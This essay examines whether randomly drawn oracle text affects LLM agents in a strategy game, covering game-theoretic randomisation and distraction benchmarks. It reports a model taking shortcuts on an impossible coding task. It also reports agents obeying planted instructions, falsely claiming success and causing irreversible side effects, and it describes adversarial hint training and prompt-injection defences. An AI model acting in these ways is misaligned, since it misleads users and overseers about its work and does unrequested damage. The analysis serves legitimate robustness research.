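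A model's choices can change a lot when it is told which emotion to have. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning model Qwen3-4B on choices between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. Without an emotion prompt, the model nearly always chose the option worth more on average, which in this example is the gamble, at $10. When told to simulate fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, and milder wording didn't reliably weaken the effect. Anger made it gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount.

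Tak and colleagues attribute this to how the model reasons. It keeps a neutral tone and uses the emotion as a premise, reasoning that it is supposed to be afraid and that frightened people avoid gambles, so it declines. When they instead altered the model's internal activations to represent fear, the shift was smaller and still depended on the odds, as it does in people. The shift produced by prompting is mostly the model following instructions. Han's agent doesn't seem to have used its readings this way, since neither the hexagrams' themes nor the cards' postures predicted its orders.

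Emotion-like states inside a model may still affect its behaviour. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder, a representation of desperation grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed at a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, and this made it more likely to take shortcuts. The task itself triggered the representation in that case. To have a similar effect, an unrelated sad story would have to activate such a representation and keep it active while the model worked on something else.

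Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested something much closer to this with agents playing the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 per draw and make money in the long run. The player has to learn this from the results, and the score is the number of draws from the profitable decks minus the number from the losing ones.

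Before the game, Ho and colleagues had the model describe a scene that would provoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. The scene stayed in the conversation, but the game's instructions didn't refer to it. They tested four models in three agent designs: one that received only the history of results, one that also reasoned before each draw, and one that wrote short lessons for itself. Each combination of model and design played 18 times per emotion.

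On average, the emotions made no significant difference to the scores. With 18 runs in each group, though, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least nearly one standard deviation. The result rules out a large effect in most of these agents but not a moderate one.

Anger had some effects in particular combinations of model and agent design. Among the agents that wrote themselves lessons, those running on GPT-oss-20b usually recovered after a bad first 20 draws, but angry ones recovered less. When Qwen2.5-7B had only the history of results, anger made the agent settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003), which would remain significant after correcting for all twelve combinations. With the same design, anger delayed the choice in GPT-oss-20b. Neither change consistently improved or worsened scores in the next 20 draws.

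Which way an emotional passage shifts an agent's choices depends on the model and on how the agent stores its experience, so a designer can't assume that an angry passage makes agents reckless or that a sad one makes them careful. The effect also seems much weaker than questionnaire scores would suggest.

### Does a tarot deck set a tone?

Chan's "cumulative tonal amplification" hypothesis, that a deck with 58% defensive cards gradually made Han more cautious, is a priming explanation. The deck's tilt is weak in any one round but fairly dependable over a whole game. At three cards per round, a 20-round game uses 60 cards, of which about 35 would be defensive, with a standard deviation of about 4. Fewer than half would be defensive in only about one full game in twelve. But defensive cards would outnumber the others by only about 10 in a typical full game, so the agent would have to be very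 sensitive to the balance for this to raise the hold rate by 17 points.

The 58% figure also measures advice rather than tone, because it counts the posture that Chan's prompt attached to each card. The text for the Ace of Pentacles in Han's spread was cheerful, with a "new material opportunity" and a "solid foundation", but its posture was "hold". If the cards did make Han cautious, the repeated words "hold" and "retreat" are at least as likely a cause as any gloomy tone.

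If the effect accumulates, Han should hold more often as the game goes on. In the tarot games, holds made up 61.2% of its orders overall and 74.6% late in the game. But the rate rose almost as much with scrambled text, from 54.7% to 66.1%, and Chan doesn't attribute a defensive tone to that prompt. In the control games it hardly changed (44.3% and 45.0%). The late figures could come from as few as 59 orders with tarot and 56 with scrambled text, so the difference between the two rises isn't meaningful. A simpler explanation for both rises is that Han's late positions in both campaigns left it little else to do.

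It is also unclear how the tone of the spreads would accumulate. A model's later choices can depend on earlier text only if that text, or something written because of it, is still in the context. Chan describes a store of lessons carried from game to game but no record of earlier spreads carried from round to round. If each round's prompt contained only the current spread, the tone could build up within a game only indirectly, through the board and the messages between states. Han's stored lessons could also carry the tone, but that would make the effect grow across games.

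Neither the memory-free test nor the other experiments settle whether repeated readings affect the agent's decisions. In the memory-free test, tarot and control hold rates were similar (p = 0.73), which counts against a strong effect of any single spread, but the agent never saw a long series of them. The other experiments presented their stories, phrases and imagined scenes only once, at the start. Where their influence faded, a fresh reading every round might have sustained it.

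A direct test would show the agent a record of 20 earlier spreads and then one of Chan's fixed boards. The spreads would come from decks with 20%, 50% or 80% defensive cards, except for the final spread, which would be the same in every version. Half of the runs would omit the posture labels. If Han held more often after decks with more defensive cards, but only when the labels were present, it would be responding to accumulated advice. To test tone separately, the experimenter could balance the labels and vary only the mood of the card meanings, pairing some gloomy cards with "advance" and some cheerful ones with "hold".

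## When a random draw can improve a decision

Text drawn at random, with a shuffled deck or yarrow stalks, can be useful to an agent in some common situations, even when the text is irrelevant to the decision. A shift in the agent's choice after irrelevant text usually looks like an error, and there is a general argument that such text can't improve a decision, but the argument rests on assumptions that fail in these situations.

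### Why drawn text should not matter

Suppose that Han's agent expects 5 points if it holds and 3 if it moves, and then reads Hexagram 6. The draw is independent of the situation, so it changes none of the chances behind those estimates. For any action *a*, situation *s* and text *t*,

$$E[\text{payoff} \mid a, s, t] = E[\text{payoff} \mid a, s]$$

Holding is still worth 5 and moving 3, so the agent should still hold. If it moves after half of the hexagrams, it averages only 4. More generally, write $V(a)$ for the expected payoff of action *a* and $a(t)$ for the action that the agent takes after reading *t*. Letting the text decide earns an average of the payoffs, and an average can't exceed the largest of them:

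$$\sum_t P(t)\,V(a(t)) \le \max_a V(a)$$

An independent signal therefore has no value as information, and an agent should pay nothing to see it.

This reasoning assumes that one action is strictly better than the rest, that its payoff doesn't depend on how predictable the agent is, that nobody else acts on the same draw, and that only the present decision counts. It also assumes that the agent can work out which action is best.

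### Ties

If holding and moving are both worth 5 points, choosing between them at random loses no points and saves the effort of deliberating. The Trail of Bits tarot plug-in is aimed at roughly this case. Treating two options as tied when they aren't also does little harm if their payoffs are close. With payoffs of 5 and 4.8, a fair draw averages 0.1 points less than the better option.

LLMs often break ties the same way every time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) included a game whose payoffs gave a model no reason to prefer either action. When Gemma 4 31B reasoned before answering, it chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. This is harmless for a single agent, but a thousand copies choosing between two equally good servers would all pick the one listed first. A separate random draw for each copy would spread them across both servers.

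People can also learn from their reaction to a draw. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. Someone disappointed by heads learns that they didn't value the options equally. An agent might conceivably notice a reason it had missed while explaining why a card's advice is wrong, but arguing against any other advice might work as well.

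### Keeping an opponent guessing

Suppose Han has one army left and must guard either Zheng, worth 5 points, or Shangdang, worth 3. Qin chooses one to raid. A raid on the guarded centre fails, and a raid on the other takes its full value. This is a form of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

If Han always guards Zheng because it is worth more, Qin can raid Shangdang and gain 3 points every time. If Han guards Zheng with probability *p*, Qin expects 5(1 − *p*) points from raiding Zheng and 3*p* from raiding Shangdang. Han limits its losses best by making these equal:

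$$5(1-p) = 3p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

Qin then expects 1.875 points whichever centre it raids. Game theorists call Han's random choice a mixed strategy. The independence argument fails here because the payoff of guarding Zheng depends on how often Qin expects Han to guard it.

Yarrow stalks can produce the mix exactly. Each line is broken with probability 1/16 + 7/16 = 1/2, so all 64 hexagrams are equally likely. If Han guards Zheng after Hexagrams 1 to 40 and Shangdang after Hexagrams 41 to 64, it guards Zheng with probability 40/64 = 5/8. *Music of Changing Lines* (2026) describes throwing three coins six times, which works equally well.

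The rule has to use the first hexagram, though. Under the yarrow odds, flipping the changing lines gives each line of the second hexagram a 7/16 + 3/16 probability of being broken, so figures with many broken lines come up too often. By coincidence, that probability is also 5/8, so any single line of the second hexagram would work as a draw.

Qin may know the rule, but it must not see the draw. If it did, it would raid the unguarded centre every time and gain 5/8 × 3 + 3/8 × 5 = 3.75 points on average, twice as much as before and more than it would gain if Han always guarded Zheng. Han's agent could reveal the draw by mentioning its hexagram in a diplomatic message.

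None of this uses the hexagram's meaning. *Music of Changing Lines* reports that the composer John Cage treated the I Ching as a method of pure chance, stripped of its symbolism. His approach works here because an agent that interprets the text freely has no fixed rule linking symbol to action. "Conflict" might lead it to guard either centre, and nothing sets the overall frequency to 5/8. If its interpretations led it to guard Zheng after 50 of the 64 hexagrams, Qin could raid Shangdang and expect 2.34 points. If the agent gave the same order whatever it drew, the hexagram would add no unpredictability. Chan found no link between hexagram themes and Han's orders, which is compatible with this.

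### How well LLMs randomise unaided

Token sampling makes an LLM's choices somewhat unpredictable, but they seldom occur in the right proportions. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 rock-paper-scissors experiment by Xu and colleagues. GPT-4 correctly stated that the best strategy is to play each action a third of the time, but then chose Rock in 67 of 100 independent trials. An opponent who always played Paper would have won those 67 games and, if GPT-4 split its other choices evenly, lost about 17.

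Guo and colleagues ran the same test on 20 models, with 100 games each. All 20 stated the equal probabilities correctly. The researchers measured the share of choices that would have to change to make the split even. A perfect randomiser would score about 0.06 by chance. The models scored between 0.11 (GPT-4 Turbo) and 0.67 (Qwen2.5-Max). Choosing the same action every time gives a score of 0.67.

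Word associations explain only part of the bias. Eleven models favoured Rock in every order of the options, although "paper" is more common than "rock" in large collections of text. When Guo and colleagues replaced the three names with random ten-letter strings, the models still chose unevenly, and each tended to favour certain positions in the list.

Foster tested newer models and separated the skill of choosing the right probabilities from the skill of following them. To test the second skill, the prompt told the model to pick one of two letters with a stated probability between 1% and 99%. When the probabilities were unequal, models that reasoned first almost always picked the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. An agent that behaves this way would probably guard Zheng every time if told to guard it five times in eight.

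Showing the models their previous choices replaced one pattern with another. When told to choose evenly, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could have predicted most of their choices, each one from the one before.

A random-number generator solved this part of the problem. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probabilities and the models' actual frequencies. Even perfect randomisation would leave a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, from which Foster collected more replies. The last column shows how often each model used the generator in a matching-pennies game with unequal prizes.

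| Model | Gap without generator | Gap with generator | Game decisions that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly all |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (at the highest prize) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

In that game, a player called Row wants to match a player called Column. Row's prize for matching on "Top" is two, four or eight times the base prize, depending on the version. Row should play Top half of the time in every version, because Row's mix only has to keep Column from gaining by guessing, and Column's prizes never change. Without the generator, all six models favored Top, where their own prize was larger, and at the highest prize they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People chose Top 96% of the time in the earlier experiment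 by Goeree and Holt from which Foster took the game.

Many of the replies Foster read worked out the equilibrium correctly and then settled on one action anyway. This is partly reasonable, because both actions earn the same against an opponent who mixes perfectly. But if the model always picks the same action, the opponent has a reason to stop mixing.

With the generator available, an informed opponent could gain no detectable advantage over Haiku or Luna, but could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against the other four models. Gemma 4 shows most clearly that access to a generator may not be enough, since it could follow a stated probability almost perfectly but seldom used the generator when the prizes were unequal. Foster therefore suggests prescribing the probabilities as well as supplying the generator, at least when the designer knows what they should be, and the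 40-hexagram rule does both.

### Offering a random move or a random string

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested whether models would accept a random choice made for them. The models played a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and races each horse once over seven rounds. The faster horse in each round wins a point. If a player picks at random from the remaining horses, no opponent can expect to come out ahead. Before each round, the software privately offered each model a randomly picked horse.

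Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini mostly ignored the offer. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to accept it when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium and they faced another strong model. Against weaker opponents, they tried to exploit predictable habits, which is sensible because random play protects a player but doesn't take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. When the prompt told the story of Tian Ji and encouraged clever tactics, even the strong models sometimes fell back on fixed plans. An oracle prompt also presents its draw as part of a story, so it might discourage an agent from using the randomness that could help it.

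A model can also generate its own randomness. In *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), the prompt tells the model to write a random string and calculate its choice from it. Models often add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by some number and use the remainder. Han's agent could divide by 8 and guard Zheng if the remainder is from 0 to 4. Adding many characters evens out the bias in each one. If every character has a 70% chance of an odd code, independently of the others, the sum of ten codes is odd 49.995% of the time.

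The method brought all five models tested much closer to matching unequal target probabilities, and DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came near the accuracy of an ordinary random-number generator. Misaki and Akiba also used it in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to detect patterns. The model roughly broke even with the method, did worse when told only to choose randomly, and lost consistently when allowed to use any strategy.

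In one variation, the experimenters supplied a fresh random string with each prompt, which is the closest test of applying a fixed rule to a hexagram. This also improved the results, though for unequal probabilities it worked less well than a string the model wrote itself. The method is most likely to fail at the calculation, because small models may get the arithmetic wrong and a model that uses only the first character reintroduces that character's bias.

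### Draws that several players can see

Secrecy matters when players compete, but a public draw can help them avoid a collision. Suppose Han and Wei both want the empty centre at Luoyang. A player that stays out always gains 1 point. A player that moves in gains 4 if the other stays out, but if both move in, they block each other and gain nothing. Without a signal, the fair equilibrium is for each to move in with probability 3/4. They then collide in 9 rounds out of 16, and each averages 1 point per round, the same as it would get by always staying out.

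Suppose both see the same hexagram and know that Han moves if the bottom line is solid and Wei moves if it is broken. Each averages 2.5 points. Neither gains by disobeying, because the player whose turn it is would get 1 point instead of 4, and the other would cause a collision instead of getting 1 point. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In its general form, each player may see only part of the signal.

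If Han and Wei both see the hexagram and have agreed on a rule for using it, Han can infer what Wei will do, even though the hexagram contains no information about Luoyang. A shared draw could be especially useful to copies of one model, which may otherwise make the same choice and collide. In Chan's experiment, the players had no shared signal because only Han saw the hexagram and they had not agreed on a rule for using it.

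### The hunters and the shoulder blade

In 1957, Omar Khayyam Moore proposed that divination served as a randomiser for Naskapi hunters in eastern Canada, an analysis that *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making* (Barrett and Doughty, 1999) calls classic. The hunters heated a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map of where to hunt. *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019), a blog post that quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, compares the hunt to a guessing game against the caribou. Caribou could easily avoid hunters who kept returning to the site of their last success, but the cracks don't depend on past hunts. The hunters also held the bone in a set orientation, which gave them something close to a fixed rule for reading it.

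The proposal works only if caribou learn from where hunters have been. The cracks also aren't adjusted to produce the best mix of routes, and the shape of the bone may favour some directions. People in the region also asked oracles about things randomness can't help with. The Field Museum's *shoulder blade*, a catalogue record, notes that the Montagnais of Lake St. John consulted them about the weather and illness as well as hunting.

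In his 2025 survey *Divination*, Hong argues that people consult oracles mainly because they want accurate information. His evidence includes their efforts to check the answers. Nuosu diviners in southwest China cast their twigs at least twice to confirm a verdict. The Azande of central Africa gave poison to a chicken, took its death or survival as the answer, and then tested a second chicken with the question reversed. Someone who needed only an unpredictable choice could have stopped after one draw. Repetition can also change the odds. In Taiwan, a positive answer typically requires three favourable throws in a row, which has a probability of 1/8 if each throw has an even chance of being favourable.

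Li and colleagues summarise Hong and Henrich (2021) as arguing that the social and psychological benefits of divination depend on people believing that it yields knowledge.

This is an objection to the claim that the hunters meant to randomise. A hunter who read the cracks as information could still have varied his routes unintentionally, and his belief would have kept him from ignoring the bone and returning to last week's valley. Foster's models had no such belief to make them follow a draw, and they often worked out the right mix of options but then chose one too often. To find out whether the bones helped the Naskapi, a researcher would need records of their routes and catches.

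### Exploration

A random draw may also lead an agent to try something new. Suppose Han faces ten similar decisions and holding earns 5 points each time. An untested move earns 9 points with probability 0.3 and 1 point otherwise, and a single trial reveals which. On average, the trial earns 1.6 points less than holding, but it also has a 30% chance of adding 4 points to each of the nine remaining decisions, an expected gain of 10.8 points. An agent that does this calculation will try the move without a draw, but randomness helps an agent that would otherwise hold out of habit.

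Meaningless text can sometimes improve a model's reasoning. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) placed a long row of slashes before math problems. Average scores rose in all six models tested, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on one benchmark and 0.2 to 5.2 on a harder one. The researchers trace the gains to the network's first layer, where the slashes draw a little attention away from the other tokens and leave fewer activations near zero. Altering the activations directly had a similar effect. But the slashes are the same every time, so they don't lead the model to try different approaches on different runs.

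Misaki and Akiba's experiments on open-ended requests come closer to exploration. When DeepSeek-R1 answered the same request eight times, it gave an average of 4.7 distinct answers when told to be diverse, and 6.2 when it also built each answer from a random string. Raising the temperature to 1 gave 5.6. The random strings did not lower the quality score. An agent could use this method to draft several plans and then compare them, so a bad draw would waste only some computing time.

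Symbolic text might add more than a string of characters does, because it suggests a way of looking at the problem. The discussion of *Steelmanning Divination*, an online essay, compares the I Ching to Oblique Strategies, a deck of creative prompts co-invented by the musician Brian Eno. Such a deck's value depends on its contents. For example, Chan's mostly defensive tarot deck would be little use to an agent that already holds too much.

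Chan suggests that oracles could make agents explore more, since they seem to change behaviour without improving it. The proposed test is whether agents with an oracle use a wider range of actions over a campaign than control agents do, regardless of who wins. Nobody has run it, but Han's orders allow a rough check. Entropy measures how evenly the orders are spread over the four types, from 0 bits if all are of one type to 2 bits for an even split. It was 1.48 bits for the control, 1.52 for the I Ching, 1.44 for tarot and 1.52 for scrambled text. By this measure the oracles hardly widened Han's range, and tarot slightly narrowed it. However, the four types are coarse, so an agent that moved to five different territories would look the same as one that always moved to Luoyang.

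Even a wider range of orders would not be enough to improve the agent's decisions, because an agent that chose its orders by rolling dice would have the widest range. Exploration helps only if the agent recognises which experiments worked and repeats them. Some of the lessons that Han's agent stored linked the outcome to the hexagram, which has no bearing on the next game. A lesson about the agent's own moves might have been useful there.

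## Testing and protecting agents that read irrelevant text

Most of the irrelevant text an agent reads enters its context by accident. For example, a coding agent opens outdated documentation, or a research agent opens pages on unrelated topics. Exam questions can show whether such text changes a model's answer, but an agent's actions also change what it can read and do next.

### Why actions differ from answers

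*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) calls a change irreversible if the agent has no operation that would restore the previous state using only the information it has at that moment. By this definition, an agent that overwrites a setting without first reading the old value has made an irreversible change, even if the user remembers the value. Han can undo a move out of Zheng only if no neighbour has moved in since.

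Long tasks also give irrelevant text more chances to do damage. Suppose it has a 1% chance of changing the agent's decision at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one change in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The last step may not reveal an earlier change, because an agent that has drifted from its task can return to it for a while and then drift again.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, therefore propose a success measure that requires a correct outcome and a valid step at every point of a run of *T* steps:

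$$\text{success} = \mathbb{1}[\text{outcome correct}] \times \prod_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\text{step } i \text{ valid}]$$

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models with unclear or contradictory users and unreliable tools, which lowered success rates by about a fifth on average. Failed tool calls did the most damage. Redundant information, the category closest to an oracle reading, was one of the milder kinds of tool noise. For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise at the start or the end. The researchers suggest this is because agents reason more cautiously early on and have few choices left near the end. A test that adds irrelevant text only at the start could therefore underestimate its effect.

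### Why agents can't ignore everything around them

An agent that ignored everything except the user's instructions would be hard to distract, but it would also fail many tasks. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a test around this problem in *No More, No Less*, starting from 89 tasks in which an agent uses the command line. They removed a necessary detail from each instruction and put it in a file or command output that the agent would probably see, next to an unrelated request. In one task, the agent has to recover data from a damaged database. The text it finds contains the number of records, 11, and a request to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

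Cue utilisation *U* is how often an agent solves a task after seeing the missing detail, counting only tasks it can solve with full instructions. Distraction resistance *R* is how often it sees the unrelated request and doesn't carry it out. Task alignment is their product, *T* = *U* × *R*. The table shows five of the ten agents tested.

| Agent | Solved with full instructions | *U* | *R* | *T* |
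|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally capable, but GPT-5.5 carried out most of the unrelated requests and Claude very few. Agents often finished the user's task and also did the extra work, so a test that checked only the task would have missed the problem. The product *T* is a rough summary, because it equals the share of runs that succeed in both respects only if the two kinds of failure are independent.

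Relevance made the requests harder to resist. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of requests unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the general workspace, and 50% of those written to fit the task closely. The agents in this comparison were also 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to carry out a request when the useful detail was placed next to it.

An agent would hardly ever save the kernel version by chance, so this experiment has almost no noise floor. But it measures whether agents obey irrelevant requests, and a hexagram contains no request for a particular action. The closest thing to a request in Chan's experiment is a tarot card labelled "Posture: retreat", which appears in the same prompt as Han's legal orders and uses the language of the game.

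### Unrelated documents and opinions

*Lost in the Noise* tested seven models on eleven datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. It presented each problem alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a "hard negative", a passage written to resemble the problem without helping to solve it. The paper reports that average performance fell by up to 80%.

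That figure exaggerates the typical loss because it uses the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply. For the worst-affected model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reported drop was 64% with random documents and 81% with hard negatives. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores fell by 25% and 45%. Most of the difference comes from one tool-use score, which fell from 10.2 to 1.7 with random documents and to 0.8 with hard negatives.

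The paper also says that random text alone can cause misalignment, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias. But in the paper's results table, 60.5% is the score with hard negatives, and the score with random documents is 90.0%.

Tools didn't protect the models from distractors. In *Lost in the Noise*, models with a search tool and a calculator scored higher than plain models on clean problems but lower when distractors were present. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, also found that tool users did worse on arithmetic problems with distractors, by 14 to 33 points on average across three models. The distractors can't explain that gap, because it was just as large on the original problems without them. GPT-4.1-mini's score on the original problems fell from 93.2% without tools to 75.4% with a calculator. The format for calling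 tools seems to have caused most of the loss.

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) studied how agents behave after reading an opinion unrelated to their task. Before researching a topic on the web, an agent running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano had a conversation containing arguments against its view on a controversial question, a neutral conversation of the same structure, or no conversation. After the persuasive conversation, the agent spent 56% longer on the research than after the neutral one (96 seconds against 61) and visited 16% more web domains (2.42 against 2.08).

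Without any conversation, however, the agent took 83 seconds and visited 2.47 domains, which is closer to its behaviour after persuasion than after the neutral conversation. The coding tasks had the same pattern, with average coding times of 21 seconds after no conversation, 25 after persuasion and 51 after the neutral conversation. Agents that had changed their opinion also behaved much like agents that hadn't. Jeong and colleagues attribute the differences to persuasion, but something in the neutral conversation could equally have altered the agent's behaviour. Chan's experiment has no condition without a reflective prompt, so a similar problem there would go undetected.

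In a second experiment, Jeong and colleagues told the agent just before the task whether it believed a claim. It made 3.2 searches on average when told it believed the claim, 4.4 when told it disbelieved it, and 4.3 after a neutral statement. This is better evidence that a short passage can change how an agent works, because the result for belief differs from both of the others. But the main experiment's web runs used only five research topics. If the second experiment used the same five, we can learn little from its 250 runs per condition about how the effect would carry over to other topics.

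### Comparing a task with its twin

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) has the cleanest design. Lia and Dipta built several versions of each of 618 tasks in nine simulated apps. The "twin" is the clean version, and the others add one or more of four hazards without changing the instruction or the correct result. For each hazard, the table shows the share of tasks solved on the twin that models failed when the hazard was added, averaged over 16 models.

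| Hazard | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task | 42.2% |
| A change fails without the agent learning whether it took effect | 21.8% |
| A text asks for a change in an app outside the task | 19.3% |
| A text planted in a record asks for an unrelated action | 9.7% |

With all the applicable hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Irreversible side effects outside the task rose from 1.5% to 20.0% of runs, and unfounded claims of success or of actions taken rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. Trying again often didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of the clean tasks in a single attempt, but given four attempts it solved only 44.0% of the hazardous ones. These results show how much damage a distracted agent can cause, but they don't estimate the effect of an oracle, because none of the hazards is random text.

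Lia and Dipta also recorded whether each text reached the agent. With all hazards present, agents followed the text planted in a record in 10.2% of all runs, but in 19.5% of the runs in which they had read it. The lower rate overstates how well agents resist the text because it includes runs in which they never read it. This difference matters less for Han, whose prompt always includes the reading, than for an agent that has to find the text.

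### Accidental and chosen text

An agent that reads one random passage faces the average effect of such passages. Someone who chooses the passage can look for the worst one. Suppose each random text has a 5% chance of flipping a particular decision, independently of the others. A single accidental text flips it one time in 20, but a person who can try 20 texts has a

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

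chance of finding one that does.

The chance that a search succeeds depends heavily on whether flips are independent from one text to the next. If one decision in ten flips after half of all texts and the other nine never flip, the average is still 5%, but even a long search would succeed for only one decision in ten. The real situation is probably between this case and full independence, because some decisions are closer calls than others.

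Passing a test with random text is therefore weak evidence of security. If none of 60 random texts flips a decision, the true rate could still be nearly 5% at the 95% confidence level, which is consistent with the 64% above. To show that someone with 20 tries has less than a 1% chance of flipping a decision, a tester would need about 6,000 random texts without a flip. Even that test would not be enough, because a person who can learn from failed attempts would do better than random search.

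*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that deliberately chosen text does more than add noise. The researchers trained a small model to write misleading hints for mathematics problems, typically half-true continuations of the mathematics. These hints lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points. Wang and colleagues also tuned their noise, using o3 as the target, so their average loss of a fifth probably overstates the effect of accidental noise.

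### What the defences cost

Removing irrelevant text is the simplest defence, and it takes almost no effort if the developer put the text there. Filtering text that the agent finds requires judging what is relevant, which can be as hard as the task itself. Mavali and colleagues tested six defences designed against malicious instructions. One, a filter called SIC, cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini carried out unrelated requests from 65% to 3%, but it also cut the share of tasks solved from 36% to 1% because it removed necessary details along with the requests. Another, Task Shield, cut the rate of unrelated actions to 7% while the agent still solved 33% of tasks, but it didn't work as well for the other two models.

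Instructions to ignore irrelevant text are easy to add but unreliable. They helped somewhat with arithmetic distractors but did little against expert predictions used as anchors. In tests by Mavali and colleagues, simple reminders and markers around tool output reduced agents' successes less than the filters did, but stopped fewer unrelated actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studied agents that inherited another model's context in simulated stock trading. A more explicit system prompt helped only some model families keep to their goal.

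Reasoning reduced the effect of random letters but sometimes made distractors that looked like evidence more harmful. Wang and colleagues' results don't consistently support their conclusion that reasoning models are generally less robust, which they attribute to the models building arguments around the noise. Of the seven models listed with reasoning both on and off, five lost a smaller share of their successes on customer-service tasks with tool noise when reasoning was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate, for example, fell from 73% to 57% with reasoning and from 71% to 48% without. Reasoning also adds time and tokens to every task, including those with no distractors.

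Training changes the model's weights, so only someone with access to them can use this defense. *Lost in the Noise* compared several methods on problems with added distractors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The paper's method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), adds a reward when the model identifies the useful passage in its reasoning. The table gives the unweighted average of the eleven scores with random documents present.

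| Method | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 36.2 | 52.6 |
| Prompting | 46.6 | 39.7 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.9 | 41.3 | 37.9 |
| Reward for correct answers | 47.7 | 42.6 | 53.3 |
| Reward for correct answers and RARE | 51.0 | 45.2 | 54.6 |

RARE did best for all three models, but it gained only 2 points for the largest. Fine-tuning lowered the scores of both Qwen models by about 15 points. Some of RARE's improvement may come from general skill rather than resistance to distraction, since it reportedly also improves performance on clean problems. RARE needs training problems with a passage known to be useful, and an oracle reading doesn't contain one.

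*Seirênes* trains one model in two roles. As the reasoner, it solves a problem *q* with and without a hint *h*. As the adversary, it writes the hint and earns a reward equal to the damage:

$$R_{\text{adversary}} = \hat{p}(q) - \hat{p}(q, h)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that succeed. The adversary gets little reward on problems that the reasoner already fails, so it concentrates on problems that the reasoner can solve but might be misled into getting wrong. Hints that changed as the model improved worked better than a fixed set, even when a stronger model had written the fixed ones.

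Training with *Seirênes* raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints by 7 to 10 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for part of that gain. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 47.8 to 58.0 with *Seirênes* and to 53.7 with the best ordinary method given the same training budget. The effect on distraction was smaller. The average loss from added distractors across three tests fell from 10.5 to 8.1 points, and the loss didn't fall on one of them. *Seirênes* needed 24 attempted solutions per problem, compared with 8 in ordinary training.

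Neither method has been shown to protect an agent from acting on a random reading. *Seirênes* covers only mathematics and question answering, and the tool-use scores in *Lost in the Noise* changed little for the largest model. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), which trains agents in noisy environments, notes that most work on noise has measured the problem without training agents to handle it.

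Limits on memory target text that stays in context after its task is over. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which users replaced or withdrew earlier requests. An explicit, up-to-date list of requirements raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. But general-purpose methods for managing context, including external memory, gave little protection in *Lost in the Noise*. These methods rely on a language model to decide what to keep, and irrelevant text can distract that model too.

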